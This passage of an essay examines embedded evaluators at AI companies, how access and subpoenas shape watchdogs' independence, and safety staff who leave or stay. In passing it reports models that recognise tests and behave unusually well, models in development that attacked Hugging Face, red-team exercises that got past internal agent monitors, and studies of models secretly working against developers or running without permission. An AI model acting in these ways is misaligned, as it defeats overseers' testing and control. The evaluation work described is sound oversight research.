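Apollo, a company that studies deception by AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests miss a great deal. Some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, came from models that were still in development. Much also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. Models can also sometimes tell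 when they are being tested, and may then behave unusually well. Apollo was hoping to work inside AI companies as an embedded evaluator when it made this argument, but the point about Hugging Face is hard to dispute.

An evaluator with access to the companies' internal records could have quickly settled some of their disputes with The Midas Project, such as whether OpenAI assigned its models the risk tiers missing from its safety reports, and what Google meant by "additional safety evaluations" for Deep Think. The companies' published frameworks don't answer these questions.

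Inside access also lets evaluators attack a company's defences. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. That autumn METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it carried out with Redwood Research. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving a personal view, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because the companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could verify and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An embedded evaluator can establish whether a test took place but, without agreed rules like those an accountant uses to check a company's books, often has to judge what the result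 means, and readers then have to trust that judgment.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access, and Altman responded with a similar pledge on 12 September. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun to carry out Amodei's promise. Six people from METR received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can redact non-public information. METR may then tell readers that Anthropic has redacted material and whether that material was important to the findings.

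OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares them with Anthropic's.

| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research | Six people, employee-like | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
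| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Redaction of confidential information; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | Redaction; no published results on models used only internally |
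| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Versions of the model and records from that run | Redaction of confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers placed within OpenAI | Findings go first to OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to wait. In September it published principles for outside assessors that included time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers commonly accept such a delay, since publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay makes less sense when the finding is that a company ignored its own rules, because attackers can't exploit that and the public may need to know before the next release. METR published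 its first findings under the new Anthropic arrangement three weeks after the announcement, so any wait there was short.

The rule on employees' remarks may be the most restrictive. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish anything based on a conversation with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding. But if an engineer told Apollo that a manager had cut a safety test short, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the story. Apollo could then tell readers only that the company had declined and how this limited its conclusions. OpenAI cannot, however, demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

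Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the terms of the arrangement unusually plainly. The nonprofit takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and had to approve the staff Transluce sent. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and what it received. It may study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but may not publish results on it, which is a serious gap because at least one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was unreleased. The uncensored report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone with authority over the company will see what the public does not. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, and Christiano are the only two directors who do not sit on both boards.

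Goodfire is different because it is a business and the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor watchdog because OpenAI might buy it.

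Altman had promised employee-level access, but Transluce writes that the access it received "is not comparable" to that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which it does, but the accord asked only for an independent evaluator. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI does not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with broader access in early 2027, so the company may still keep the promise.

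### Reports that criticised the host

The simplest way to see whether access has made an evaluator less critical of a company is to read what it publishes about that company. METR has criticised Anthropic several times. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report about AI systems that do AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to change the public text in response, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could compare them.

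A sharper disagreement followed in November, over Anthropic's public report from August. Anthropic's policy had treated a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold, and the report described the boost that AI gave the company's research as large but still short of that. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The private version also said that the estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible. But METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

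In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider comparing published documents could not have found this. The review is the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can check a company's statements against what it knows.

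Readers still have to take much of METR's assessment on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", a reason that is hard to object to given the company's stated fear of a race. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not show. But other experts cannot check those conclusions from a list of what is missing, and METR says much of the material had several plausible interpretations.

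Anthropic had more power under older terms, which allowed it to block publication of the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but it does not show how Anthropic would have used its veto on a damaging one, and a reviewer who knows about a veto may avoid writing one.

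None of these criticisms did Anthropic much harm. They concerned the quality of an argument or the wording of an estimate, and in November METR accepted the company's main conclusion. The real test of independence will come when an evaluator believes its host should hold back a model worth billions of dollars and the host disagrees.

### How the need for access can soften a report

METR has supplied the clearest evidence that its relationships with AI companies affect its work. Early in 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its dependence on good working relationships with companies had shaped the study's design and smaller decisions along the way. It let any company withdraw silently, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part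 and left. It challenged relatively few redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main question.

METR is describing influence that took place, though it stands by its conclusions, and a careful researcher with no ties to anyone would also leave out a claim that was weak and beside the point. No company had to threaten anything, because METR anticipated what would preserve its access and made small adjustments. The avoided comparisons are probably the biggest loss to readers, because comparisons put pressure on the companies that lag behind. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators not depend on the company financially or operationally. By METR's own account, an evaluator that needs to be invited back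 cannot fully meet the operational condition.

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who sit inside large banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot expel its supervisors, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. The objection is sound, but the banking example also suggests that guaranteed access would not be enough. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision before the financial crisis. Beim found that its staff had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Working among bankers every day had weakened their supervision, even though they had legal powers and secure access.

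The best evidence on how to keep auditors from favoring the companies they audit comes from factories in India. Plants in the state of Gujarat had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports a test of a different system on 473 plants. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and their plants polluted less.

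The Gujarat study was an experiment, so unlike the passive smoking study, it shows that the ties caused the false reports. It does not show which change mattered most, because the researchers made them all at once. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they evaluate, so they avoid one fault of the Gujarat system. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats the evaluators' work. A government agency or an industry fund could assign the evaluators instead, and a second group could check a sample of their findings under the same confidentiality rules.

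### Subpoenas to nonprofits

Companies can also pressure watchdogs they have not given access to. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. As part of that case, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to nonprofits that had criticised the change. NBC News counted at least seven, including The Midas Project, Encode and the Future of Life Institute.

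Jason Kwon publicly gave OpenAI's reasons. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and several groups had opposed the restructuring at about the same time, so OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating them. It was fair to ask this of the Future of Life Institute, which had received millions of dollars from Musk a decade earlier. The Midas Project and Encode denied taking his money.

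The demands went beyond funding. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said that OpenAI had asked for the group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that his subpoena, which a sheriff's deputy delivered to his home, also covered private messages about SB 53, then before the Legislature. A list of a watchdog's sources would be far more useful to a company than to a court deciding who was paying for a campaign. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so.

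Johnston said that insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after the subpoenas, a serious problem for an organisation with a handful of staff. The subpoenas did not silence it, since it went on to accuse OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times in 2026. They may have discouraged other groups, but this is almost impossible to prove or rule out, because a small charity that decided to criticise some other company instead would leave no record of the decision.

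### Leaving and staying

Some employees think they can do more good outside the companies. Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher quoted earlier on "gambling with our lives", resigned in September 2026, judging that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reported that Robinson called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is more useful to watchdogs than Coxon's because OpenAI's safety reports are among the main documents they rely on.

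On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an essay advising safety-minded employees to do what some had already done. There are good reasons for that advice. Safety staff make a company's products easier to sell and its promises easier to believe, whether or not anyone acts on their warnings. A safety team that management consults and then overrules would fit Gamson's definition of co-optation, which is acceptance without gains. Many employees also own shares, so a slowdown they might recommend could cost them a fortune.

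One argument for staying at an AI company is that if everyone who worries about catastrophe left, the companies would release the same models with nobody inside raising the subject. Employees can also see things that no framework discloses. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction from AI within a decade above 10% and has stayed. His position is more consistent than it first sounds because he considers current models low-risk.

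OpenAI's history gives each side some support. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control superhuman AI. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised computing power. Staying had not made OpenAI keep its promise, and outsiders learned of the failure only after people left. But they could not have learned of it without people who had been there to see it, and Leike stayed in the industry by joining Anthropic.

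A resignation attracts attention once, and the former employee's knowledge of the company gradually goes out of date. The influence of employees who stay is harder to observe. For example, the employees' open letter of July 2026 came before Amodei's call to slow down, but the reasons he gave would have been enough to explain the call without the letter.
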